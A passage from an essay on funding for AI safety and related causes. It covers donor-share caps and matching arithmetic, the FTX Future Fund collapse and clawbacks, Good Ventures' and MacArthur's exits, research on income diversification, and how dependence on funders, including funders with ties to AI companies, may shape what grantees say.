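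A cap of this kind limits what even an unlimited fortune can do. Let G be the large funder's gift, E the money from everyone else, and r the largest share the organisation will accept from one donor:

G ÷ (G + E) ≤ r

G ≤ rE ÷ (1 − r)

If an organisation needs $10 million, has raised $2 million from other donors and won't let one donor supply more than half of its funding, the largest funder can give at most $2 million. The organisation then has $4 million and is $6 million short, even if the funder is willing and able to give more.

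If an outside donor now gives another dollar, the large funder can give another dollar too. In general each outside dollar releases r ÷ (1 − r) dollars:

| Cap on one donor | Released by each outside dollar | Total income with $2 million from others | Outside money needed to reach $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | $0.50 | $3 million | $6.7 million |
| One half | $1 | $4 million | $5 million |
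| Two thirds | $2 | $6 million | $3.3 million |
| 80 percent | $4 | $10 million | $2 million |

If the large funder will cover at most half of the organisation's $10 million budget, each outside dollar up to $5 million brings in another from the large funder. After that, the budget can be fully met, and any further gift reduces what the large funder needs to pay. The effect of outside gifts can therefore switch from matching to funging without any announced change of policy, and a donor who doesn't know how much others have given can't tell which applies.

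Many organisations may not stay under such a cap. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, puts Coefficient's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025. The other funders it lists gave roughly $150 million between them, though many of the figures are guesses. For Coefficient to provide no more than half of every grantee's income, its grantees would have needed at least $400 million from others. Governments, companies and individual donors also contribute, and a university can take a large grant without coming near a cap. But these are unlikely to account for the missing $250 million, especially as some of the $150 million went to groups Coefficient doesn't fund. Many grantees probably relied on Coefficient for more than half of their income without wanting to.

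Recent grants make the target harder to reach. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports a $68 million renewal for Epoch AI over three years and more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two. To keep Coefficient's share of their budgets to half, Epoch would have to raise almost $23 million a year from other donors and Redwood about $35 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to give about $30 million to all its grantees in 2026. Coefficient doesn't say what share of either budget it pays, so these groups may have set no cap on that share or may have other large donors.

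Funding from other donors is growing, however. The bulletin's estimates for 2026 add up to nearly $800 million from funders other than Coefficient, compared with $1 billion from Coefficient. More than three quarters of the $800 million is expected to come from Longview Philanthropy and the OpenAI Foundation, so a group that can't get funding from either may not notice much difference.

### The claim that outside donors can do 2 to 5 times as much good

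In October 2025, Coefficient Giving told prospective donors that it could typically recommend AI safety grants "2-5x as cost-effective" as Good Ventures' marginal ones, meaning the weakest grants Good Ventures was still willing to make. Coefficient published no calculation, but the cap formula gives some idea of what would have to be true for this estimate to hold.

Say that a marginal dollar from Good Ventures does one unit of good, and a dollar to some capped organisation does v units. An outside donor gives a dollar, which releases another from Good Ventures. The organisation gets $2 and does 2v units of good, but Good Ventures now has a dollar less for its marginal grants, which costs one unit:

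value of the outside dollar = 2v − 1

The outside dollar does 2 units of good if the organisation is worth 1.5 times the margin, and 5 if it is worth three times the margin. So one-for-one release could produce Coefficient Giving's whole range without the organisations being extraordinarily good. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient's annual letter that many of its best grants were far above the bar.

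Leaving out the one-unit subtraction makes matches look better than they are. An organisation at the margin would appear to offer 2 units per dollar, even though the match adds nothing. The subtraction should be smaller if Good Ventures' dollar would otherwise have gone unspent. If idle money is again worth half a unit, an outside dollar to an organisation at 1.5 does 2.5 units of good.

No match is needed when Good Ventures has declined a project for reasons unrelated to its merit. The best of these projects could easily be worth several times as much as Good Ventures' marginal grants, because Good Ventures would normally have funded them first but has not.

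Coefficient's other two arguments do less to support the figure. It points out that AI safety gets too little money, but this makes a Good Ventures dollar valuable too, so it can't explain why an outside dollar would do more. Coefficient also says that other funders can correct its blind spots. That is an important reason to want independent funders, and Coefficient gives the example that it was slow to expand technical safety research while the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some. But a donor who follows Coefficient's recommendations doesn't correct its blind spots.

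The 2025 multiple is a poor guide to what a donor would find now. It is likely to shrink as more donors act on it, because the best opportunities are funded first and groups with caps eventually raise enough elsewhere. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes, more than twice the previous year's figure. On the other hand, Good Ventures' own AI giving has grown so fast that its marginal grants may now be weaker, which would raise the multiple.

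Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, cites the 2 to 5 times figure to argue for creating more funders of Coefficient's size. Lewars runs an advisory service for major donors and discloses this interest. A second funder that large would help the organisation in the example above, which could take $5 million from each and stay within its cap. But with that much outside money, the cap would no longer limit the organisation, and most of the extra value from releasing Good Ventures' dollars would be gone. So the figure supports the early steps towards a second large funder much better than the later ones.

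Coefficient could make the claim easier to check by publishing the grants it recommended to outside donors, with the estimates it made at the time. For capped organisations, the main question is whether Good Ventures gave more when outside money arrived and held back when it didn't. The best evidence would come from the formal one-for-one matches that Coefficient has occasionally offered. If Good Ventures ended up giving the unclaimed money to the same groups, the matches drew no extra money from it. Independent evaluators could also score a mixture of outside recommendations and marginal Good Ventures grants without knowing which were which. Until someone runs these checks, the range is an estimate that seems sincere but comes from an adviser that wants more clients. The direction seems right to me on the arithmetic alone, but the size is unproven.

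### Whether a small donor's gift adds anything

Someone with $5,000 to give may reasonably suspect that a large funder would have paid anyway. The 2015 split was meant to remove this worry, but an article published by IEET pointed out that it couldn't do so completely, because another large donor may cover the rest even if Good Ventures keeps to its share.

Forethought, which researches how the world should prepare for advanced AI, is a recent example. Its *2025 Fundraiser* asked for $2.4 million to cover its baseline budget until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand. Both Coefficient and Longview had endorsed Forethought and were recommending it to donors they advise. A small donor could take the endorsements as a sign of quality, but they also made it more likely that someone richer would pay. A small gift would help Forethought expand if it was otherwise going to raise, say, $3 million,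 but would only save another donor some money if it was going to raise the full $3.9 million anyway.

A gift that saves another donor money still has value, because that donor can spend the money on something else. Suppose a dollar to an organisation does 2 units of good, there is a 50 percent chance that a large funder would have given it anyway, and the large funder's marginal grants do 1 unit of good per dollar. A small donor's dollar then does an expected 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.5, units of good. In the worst case, when the large funder would certainly have given the money, the gift does as much good as adding a dollar to the large funder's budget. That is a decent result if the funder is short of money, but a disappointing one if it is short of people to investigate grants.

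Small donors can be more confident that their gifts add something when they give where a large donor can't or won't. Karnofsky followed this principle in his own donations. In a collection of staff members' giving plans, GiveWell (2016) quotes him on a gift to a political campaign, where the law set the same contribution limit for him as for a billionaire. Small, early projects that busy grantmakers put off can offer a similar opening, especially to a donor who already knows the applicant.

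This is also the best argument for letting large funders fill the gaps at well-known organisations. Small donors would then have to look elsewhere, and some would find projects that no grantmaker had heard of. But others might give up or support something worse, and nobody seems to have measured which is more common. After the $1 billion allocation, *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* advised people who give thousands of dollars to carry on as before, and people who give millions to build up other funders and charities. Its writer discloses that they run a global health fund that could benefit from this advice.

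Hoffman thought that large funders crowded out other people's attention even more than their money, and knew of several people who had been reluctant to investigate a project for fear of getting in Open Philanthropy's way. A small donor who assumes that Coefficient has already looked at everything may leave a project unexamined when Coefficient's staff are too busy to open the application. As an easy remedy, Hoffman suggested publishing a list of planned, ongoing and abandoned investigations so that outsiders can see which projects nobody is investigating.

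## What happens when a dominant donor withdraws or fails

An organisation that limits the share of its funding that comes from its largest donor gives up money now to survive losing that donor later. The value of this protection depends on how donors leave. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days in 2022, Good Ventures stopped funding a few kinds of work in 2024, and the MacArthur Foundation took about two years to end its nuclear security funding.

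### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, an average of about $500,000, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of Reuters' reporting. Its staff resigned on November 10, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they warned of "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor."

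Grantees who were still waiting for their money never received it. Some had already planned around it, including researchers at leading universities. At least 20 of these researchers had won grants of more than $100,000.

Grantees could also lose money they had already received. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed and use them to repay creditors, which is known as a clawback. FTX's creditors included customers whose deposits had disappeared. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that its two charities, which then housed 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruism projects, paid the estate $26,786,503, the same amount they had received from FTX in 2022. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX money.

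GiveWell got better terms. It had directed a $1.5 million grant of FTX money to its recommended charities in May 2022, and FTX's estate proposed that GiveWell and the fund that had passed on the money each repay half, less costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 in May 2024 so that the charities wouldn't face claims themselves. It paid from unrestricted funds, which meant that its other supporters covered part of the loss caused by FTX.

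Many small grantees probably kept their money. In *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly quotes a court-appointed examiner's finding that the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations and thought the smallest weren't worth pursuing. But Molly, who was following the case with Open Philanthropy's lawyers, knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters. The estate had until November 2024 to file new claims, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A researcher who had spent a small grant by the end of 2022 could therefore have worried about repaying it for almost two more years.

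Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on biosecurity, AI risk or building the community around these causes, including people who had been paid but wanted to return the money. It judged these applications by the same standard as others, with some allowance for the benefits of stability, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. It didn't expect to insure grantees against clawbacks. One commenter thought insurance would be cheap, but another pointed out that an estate is more likely to sue someone who has a rich insurer. Open Philanthropy later recommended $753,162 to help individual grantees with career transitions. Its total support was larger, because it recorded grants to affected organisations separately.

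The available assets of Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, also fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. They had recovered only about half of the loss by early 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's review of the period. Just as the Future Fund's grantees needed its help, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on existential risk for a few months and then raised its funding bar. Its staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in this area over the previous 18 months. By value, about 40 percent would have met the higher bar outright and another 30 percent only under certain conditions.

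Smaller funders were also short of money. In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had about $993,000 in reserve and was spending around $1 million a month. It had raised its funding bar, and 28 percent of its earlier 2022 grants would not have met the new one. A fund like this can cut its spending quickly by making fewer grants, but that leaves applicants short of money.

### Good Ventures' partial exit

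In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of sub-causes and no longer expand into new causes by default. These sub-causes made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. Open Philanthropy had recently been giving more than $750 million a year, mostly from Good Ventures, so the cut was probably worth less than about $40 million a year. Good Ventures said its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many strategies, though concern for its reputation also played a part. It said the decision didn't reflect the value of the grantees' work.

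A grant that is a small part of a donor's budget can be a large share of the grantee's budget. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, lost two of its three large funders in two years, although having three had looked like reasonable protection. It had already spent or committed its FTX money when the exchange failed, and it was in debt until around the third quarter of 2023. Then it lost Good Ventures too. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, quotes Lightcone's explanation that only the Survival and Flourishing Fund remained of its three biggest funders. Lightcone added that it had reasons not to rely on that fund either.

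Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost funding for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Navigation Fund, another funder, agreed to support the insect work through 2026, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, but other projects still had no secure funding. It is probably common for a replacement donor to want only part of what the old one paid for, since donors have their own interests.

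Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before it announced the decision, but it didn't publish a list of the sub-causes, which made it harder for other donors to find the groups that needed help. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised for the "negative surprise" and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk. He named one area, research on whether digital minds could deserve moral concern, that Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures wouldn't fund, and he asked interested donors to get in touch.

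Good Ventures partly reversed course in October 2025, more than 15 months after the announcement. It became open to funding work on digital minds again, as well as a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups and a few smaller areas, which it would consider case by case. The change could help new groups but came too late for any that had already closed.

### The MacArthur Foundation and nuclear security

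The MacArthur Foundation was the largest private funder of nuclear security work when its departure became public in 2021. In 2015 it had made nuclear risk one of its "big bets", aiming to curb the materials that countries or terrorists could use to build a bomb. An outside evaluation later found no clear path to that goal. MacArthur's final grants carried some organisations into 2023, so its grantees had far more time to prepare than the Future Fund's.

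In some years before it left the field, the MacArthur Foundation supplied around half of the private money for nuclear policy worldwide. Rough estimates put philanthropic funding at nearly $50 million a year before its exit and around $30 million afterwards, a fall of about 40 percent. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund stayed, and Longview Philanthropy started a fund for nuclear weapons policy in 2022, but they didn't fill the gap. Russia invaded Ukraine while MacArthur was leaving, so funding was falling as the danger of nuclear war was rising.

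Advance notice of a donor's exit helps an individual grantee find another funder, but it doesn't bring new donors into the field. If all the grantees use the extra time to apply to the same few foundations, and those foundations don't increase their budgets, a grant to one group leaves less for the others. A gradual exit can therefore prevent sudden closures but still leave the field permanently smaller.

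### What decides whether a grantee survives

If an organisation keeps spending at the same rate, the time it has left is easy to calculate:

months until the money runs out = reserves ÷ share of income lost

Reserves here are measured in months of normal spending. Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month, has $900,000 in reserve and gets 70 percent of its income from one donor. When the donor leaves, the group still receives $30,000 a month from others and takes the other $70,000 from its reserves. Its nine months of reserves last 9 ÷ 0.7, or about 13 months.

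If the donor gives a one-year exit grant at the old rate, the group doesn't touch its reserves until that year is over and can operate for almost 25 months. The table also includes worse cases.

| What happens | Months until the money runs out |
|---|---|
| One-year exit grant at the full rate | 24.9 |
| One-year exit grant at half the rate | 18.9 |
| Donor stops at once | 12.9 |
| Donor stops at once and half of the other income disappears too | 10.6 |
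| Donor stops at once and its estate reclaims $500,000 | 5.7 |

An application to a large funder can easily take six months. This group has time for about two applications in a row without an exit grant, and about four with a full exit grant. If the estate reclaims $500,000, the group may run out of money before it hears back from anyone. In practice it would have even less time, because it needs to set aside money for severance and other closing costs.

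Advance notice that a grant won't be renewed has the same financial effect as an exit grant if the donor keeps paying in the meantime. If a grant ends in December and the donor says in January that it won't renew, the grantee has a year of full funding in which to prepare. It gets none of that time if the donor waits until December to tell it.

The group can also survive by cutting costs. If it halves its spending after three months, its money lasts more than three years, ignoring severance. But it then loses half of its work, and the people it laid off may not come back. Survival rates alone would therefore understate the damage when a donor leaves.

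The full exit grant in this example costs $840,000, which the donor could have spent on projects it now thinks are better. GiveWell nevertheless expected in 2015 to recommend exit grants often, because grantees need time to adjust and would otherwise hesitate to work with a funder that might leave abruptly. It also said that a funder should consider the possible exit grant when deciding the size of the original grant. A donor who plans three years of support and a one-year exit grant is considering a four-year commitment.

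An exit grant may cover only part of a group's work. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (2023) describes awards of $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 exit grant for work other than LessWrong and new projects. Open Philanthropy instead matched donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had received about 45 percent of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy and wanted to become more independent. For six months, Open Philanthropy gave two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. This gave the fund a strong incentive to find other donors, but it would have helped less if few small donors had responded.

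A bankrupt donor can't make exit grants, so its grantees have to rely on reserves and other donors. Reserves are hard to build from restricted grants, since unspent money normally goes back to the funder. Even reserves built from general support may be unreliable if the money came from the donor that failed, as the clawbacks showed. Donors who want their grantees to be resilient could give some money specifically for reserves, though this leaves less for current work.

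### What studies of nonprofit income have found

Researchers have long debated whether nonprofits with more sources of income are financially safer. Hung and Hager (2019) combined 258 results from 40 studies in a meta-analysis and found a small positive relationship between varied income and financial health. A meta-analysis by Lu, Lin and Wang (2019) suggested that varied income slightly reduced financial vulnerability but brought little if any gain in financial capacity, meaning the resources an organisation has to operate and grow.

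If the correlation between income diversification and financial health were 0.1, which statisticians often call small, diversification would account for only 1 percent of the variation in organisations' financial health. A typical nonprofit therefore shouldn't expect to become much safer just by adding income sources.

These studies are an imperfect guide to existential-risk work because most of them measure concentration across types of income, such as donations, government grants, fees and investment returns, often with the Herfindahl index or a similar measure. A group with 20 unrelated donors and no other income would look completely concentrated, while one that got half its money from Good Ventures and half from selling courses would look diversified. It is also hard to infer cause and effect from these studies, since good management may both attract more donors and improve an organisation's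 finances.

A simple calculation shows what more donors could do for a group. Suppose each donor has a 10 percent chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, and all of them give equal amounts:

| Number of donors | Chance of losing at least one | Chance of losing at least half the income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 4 | 34 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 0.2 percent |

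The expected loss is 10 percent of income in every row. Extra donors make small losses more common and disastrous ones much rarer, which is worthwhile for a group that can survive a small loss. But if the ten donors all hold shares in the same AI company, one crash could cause most of them to stop giving at once. FTX and Open Philanthropy both had losses in 2022, although the immediate causes were different.

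Raising money from more donors also takes more work. If each application takes 20 hours and 40 percent succeed, a group needs about 25 applications, or 500 hours, to win ten grants. That is more than a quarter of one person's working year, not counting reporting or renewals. A group of three would lose about 9 percent of its time, while a group of thirty could absorb the work easily. Open Philanthropy described one advantage of its pooled funds as letting grantees go to one place instead of cobbling together money from many sources. But a grantee that loses the support of the team running such a fund may lose several donors' money at once.

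Seeking many kinds of funding can also slow growth. Foster and Fine (2007) found that only 144 American nonprofits founded since 1970 had reached $50 million in annual revenue, and that most had raised the bulk of their money from a single type of funder, such as government. They had learned to meet that type's needs very well. One type of funder can include many separate donors, so this isn't evidence that relying on a single donor is safe. The study also looked only at organisations that had succeeded, so it can't show how many others specialised in the same way and failed.

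For a new group of three people, one large grant may well be the best choice, since they could lose months of work by looking for ten donors before they have results to show. Finding other donors becomes more worthwhile as the group hires people and signs leases, because it has much more to lose if its main donor leaves. By the time one donor pays for 30 salaries, the group can also afford a fundraiser.

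## How dependence on a funder affects what organisations say and do

An organisation whose main donor pays for 30 salaries has a reason to keep that donor happy, even when the donor shows no sign of leaving. It might soften a report, drop a project or avoid a controversial ally. Most of this can happen without the funder asking for it, or even wanting it.

### Four ways a funder's preferences reach grantees

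A funder can write its preferences into a restricted grant or rule out a kind of work, as Anthropic has done with lobbying in its Public Benefit Fund. Grantees know about these restrictions, so people can at least argue about them openly.

The influence of a funder's advice is harder to see. A grantmaker may mean it only as a suggestion, but the applicant knows who will judge the renewal, so a casual remark from a group's largest funder can weaken a project that nobody has formally rejected. In the discussion under the Good Ventures announcement of 2024, Oliver Habryka wrote that Open Philanthropy had discouraged his work on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, which he built so that donors other than Jaan Tallinn could distribute money too. He said most of this discouragement came from casual conversations with staff and people close to them. Another participant thought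 it natural for Tallinn to pay for such programmes, and Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's refusal to fund them wasn't crazy. Dustin Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more funders and was sorry if Open Philanthropy had put people off finding them.

Organisations may censor themselves even if the funder does nothing. Suppose a group gets $2 million a year from one funder and thinks that criticising it in public would raise the risk of losing the grant by 5 percentage points. The expected cost is $100,000 a year, or roughly one salary. If the same funder supplied only $400,000 and four donors who didn't mind the criticism supplied the rest, the expected cost would be $20,000. Even if the group's fear is mistaken, it has the same effect on what the group publishes.

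Finally, a funder can choose organisations that already agree with it. Those organisations grow and the others don't, even if nobody hides an opinion. People who want to start an organisation may also notice which ones get money and design theirs to match.

### Why grants give funders power

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). An organisation depends more on a supplier when it badly needs the resource, when the supplier has wide discretion over who gets it, and when few others can provide it. All three conditions often hold for an AI safety nonprofit that relies on a grant. It can't pay its staff without the money, the funder is free to refuse it, and only two or three other funders may be large enough to replace it. Moskovitz attributed his influence at Open Philanthropy to a similar dependence rather than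 to formal control, writing that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources".

Funders can depend on grantees too. If only a handful of groups can test AI models for dangerous abilities, a funder that wants such tests needs those groups, which makes it safer for them to disagree with the funder. Disagreeing is much riskier for a new team that many others could replace.

Research on American social movements has found that funders both steer organisations and select among them. J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert's *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986) showed that foundation money for the civil rights movement mostly followed protest and went largely to moderate, professionally run organisations, which is mainly a pattern of selection. Megan Ming Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) uses archives to argue that a foundation, the Garland Fund, steered the NAACP,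 the leading civil rights organisation, away from its campaign against racial violence and towards education. The NAACP's work on education later led to the Supreme Court ruling against segregated schools, so an organisation can achieve a great deal on a path its funder preferred. But on Francis's account, the funder's choice also meant that work against racial violence had to wait.

### Telling steering from selection

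A funder can end up with the same grantees holding the same opinions through steering (influencing what grantees say) or selection (choosing groups that already agree with it). For example, a funder might support 40 of 100 AI safety groups, half of which publicly criticise AI companies. If only 10 of the 40 are critical a year later, the funder may have chosen few critics, or some critics may have stopped after receiving funding.

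| | Critics among the 40 before the grant | Critics among the 40 afterwards | Critics among the other 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Steering only | 20 | 10 | 30 |

An outsider who looks only at current grantees can't tell whether the funder chose groups that already avoided criticising companies or whether groups stopped criticising them to get funding. Comparing each group's publications before and after its first grant would help, but it would miss groups that went quiet before they applied. If 10 future grantees stopped criticising companies a year before applying, a comparison of their publications just before and just after the grant would find no change, as it would if the funder had chosen groups that were never critical.

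Researchers could test in several ways whether dependence on a funder changes what organisations say. They could ask staff for their opinions anonymously and compare the answers with what the same organisations publish. They could compare groups that narrowly won a grant with groups that narrowly missed it, although the unsuccessful groups may also stay quiet if they plan to apply again. If grantees become more outspoken after a funder leaves and they lose hope of a renewal, they were probably holding back before. Drafts and emails would be the most direct evidence, since they could show who asked for a change and when.

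The evidence for each case below is weaker than this. It consists mostly of people's accounts of their own motives and their guesses about other people's.

### The dispute over Good Ventures' reputation

Habryka's best-known charge is that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, which severely limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. He made it in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said a good project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low, because Open Philanthropy's staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode of its own but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

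Habryka isn't a neutral source. His organisation, Lightcone, lost its funding from Good Ventures, and according to *Oliver Habryka interview*, he has since launched a $35 million-a-quarter project to reform grantmaking.

Moskovitz had already answered much of the charge in 2024. In the Good Ventures discussion he said "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because controversial grants also took up his energy and attention, caused him stress and used up political influence. He gave the example of insect welfare, which took little money, but which he wasn't convinced was a better use of effort than helping chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who believed in it take over. He also wrote of the grantees, "I can't divorce myself from responsibility for them, reputationally or otherwise."

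Moskovitz gives an example of being held responsible for a grantee's unrelated work. In 2019 his foundation made a grant to a group that later, through unrelated work, supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but many people in the city blamed Moskovitz anyway, and a public clarification helped only a little.

Commenters on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* disagreed about how to read these statements. One thought that reducing them to worries about reputation lost important detail and made Moskovitz look bad. Habryka replied that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but confirmed the broad picture.

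Habryka and Moskovitz both say that Good Ventures left areas that Moskovitz thought valuable in expectation, for reasons other than financial cost. Moskovitz also confirmed the shortage of contact. When Habryka suggested that Moskovitz evaluate Lightcone's work himself if he had the time, Moskovitz replied that time was the problem, and that he had disagreed with too many results to trust Open Philanthropy's judgment by default. Alexander Berger had announced that staff would need a higher bar for recommending grants that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. That supports the central part of Habryka's claim, but not the stronger version, that every project had to be obviously safe.

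The effect on grantees is less certain. Habryka thought people had begun to hold back, and Moskovitz accepted this because Habryka knew them. Moskovitz said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Habryka also expected grantmakers' estimates of a project's value to become less accurate wherever Good Ventures had strong opinions, because they had to avoid drifting too far from their main funder. This would be self-censorship by grantmakers, and a grantee might never learn that it had happened.

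In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), Luke Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy's AI grantmaking had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with the funder on major questions, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. He said grantees often disagreed with each other too, and sometimes advocated opposite policies. According to him, staff also recommended projects to other donors when Good Ventures wasn't the right match.

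These facts count against the idea that grantees are selected strictly for their opinions. But Habryka thought that disagreeing with Open Philanthropy was much safer than criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz, and the hundreds of grantees who disagree with Open Philanthropy don't show whether he was right. He offered his view as a best guess and gave no example of anyone losing a grant for such criticism.

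Muehlhauser confirmed to a commenter that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He didn't think this should change anyone's plans, since other donors had millions of dollars available for such work and his team had found few good opportunities in years of searching. Habryka answered that the team wasn't in touch with most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own and Good Ventures' earlier choices. They could both be right, because if potential founders believe the largest funder won't support them, fewer will apply, and the funder will find few good applicants.

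Habryka also estimated that about 95 percent of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced came from Good Ventures, though Muehlhauser disputed the estimate. The figure looks out of date. Coefficient directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, so Good Ventures would have had to give about $3.8 billion that year to supply 95 percent. Coefficient expected to give far less than that, $2 billion in total, in 2026. Habryka would exclude gifts that the other donors would have made anyway, but nobody has published how much those gifts were worth.

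### Critics who expect to apply again

*EA is vetting-constrained*, a 2019 post about the shortage of evaluators, is a mild example of self-censorship. Alfrink first published it anonymously and, when asked why in the comments, replied that a bad reaction from funders was unlikely but the stakes for other people's projects were too high. Alfrink claimed the post after readers liked it and one suggested that it might even improve the writer's chances of funding. So a critic who doesn't believe that funders are vindictive may still stay anonymous because of a small chance of harming colleagues.

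Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp reported pressure over a paper that criticised how scholars study existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately told them that criticising central figures would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Some of these scholars tried to stop the paper's publication. More than 20 people reviewed the paper, and the version published was the 28th. Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Others thanked them in private but wouldn't have dared to write the paper themselves.

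Cremer didn't claim that a funder had made a threat, and said the authors didn't know whether the scholars' fears were justified. Several funders quickly replied that the fears were unjustified. One wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", another promised not to hold such criticism against anyone, and the head of EA Funds said it wanted to pay for critiques. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologised for what the authors had been through and invited people to ask him for funding for similar work.

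Some readers thought much of the hostility was due to the paper's poor quality. One said it made claims without arguing for them and tried to cover too much. Such flaws could explain why reviewers disliked the paper, but not why senior people would warn its authors about funding. Cremer also thought that reviewers who identified more closely with effective altruism reacted worse.

The funders' promises probably reassured some people but couldn't entirely remove the fear of retaliation, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. If a funder turns down a critic for an ordinary reason, such as a vague plan, the critic and others may still suspect retaliation. Giving reasons could reduce this suspicion, but busy grantmakers don't have time to do so.

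Grantmakers also find it harder to learn from grantees who are careful around them. Someone who takes a job at a foundation may find that acquaintances listen more attentively, agree more often and laugh more at their jokes. Suppose half of a grantmaker's ideas are good. If a neutral expert praises 95 percent of the good ideas and 20 percent of the bad ones, the expert's praise raises the chance that an idea is good from 50 to 83 percent. If a grantee praises the same share of good ideas but, to be polite, 70 percent of the bad ones, the grantee's praise raises it to only 58 percent.

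### Ties to AI companies

Dependence matters more when a funder also has ties to the companies its grantees are supposed to watch. The best-documented case is a grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to oversee its safety and governance work with another director. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this larger arrangement in reply. It openly sought influence as part of the deal and expected the partnership to do more good than the money.

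Open Philanthropy disclosed close ties to OpenAI, which it funded. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the most suitable companies largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano. The advisers may well have been right about OpenAI's importance. Open Philanthropy also consulted other organisations and AI labs, but it didn't say whether anyone had recused themselves from the decision. OpenAI's staff reviewed the public explanation of the grant before publication.

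The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, now Daniela Amodei's husband, works there. Forbes India reported that Tuna and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. That should stop them from profiting personally if a grant helps the company. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares, a higher share price still gives them more to donate, and the transfer doesn't affect friendships or shared beliefs.

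Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported the accusation and described it as reasonable to suspect that groups like PauseAI would get little of the money from Anthropic's shares.

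Muehlhauser's 2024 post responds in general terms to charges of this kind. He wrote that most guesses about why Open Philanthropy had declined a project were wrong. He also wrote that AI companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions, and that groups Open Philanthropy had directed money to regularly proposed rules that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose. A colleague later collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies. Habryka questioned the list in the lukeprog thread, and Muehlhauser withdrew the entries for two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect, which Open Philanthropy hadn't funded. The remaining examples show that grantees can criticise the companies, but because they were hand-picked, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

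Elmore's accusation is hard to test from outside, and the public evidence doesn't establish Coefficient's motive. Coefficient could reject a group like PauseAI US because of its own ties to Anthropic, because it expects protests to backfire, or because it thinks other groups would use the money better. The charge would look weaker if Coefficient funded other groups whose success would hurt Anthropic just as much, and stronger if it consistently rejected such groups even when independent evaluators rated them highly.

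### Anthropic's staff and the groups that might audit it

Anthropic's new wealth makes this problem more direct, because its employees may soon be major donors to groups that check the company's safety claims. According to Transformer, Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged that staff "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might serve as external reviewers.

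Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. The policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model able to speed up AI research dramatically and when the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge it properly. The rules for choosing reviewers include these:

- The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.
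- The people doing the review, and everyone above them in their organisation, may not have such an interest either.
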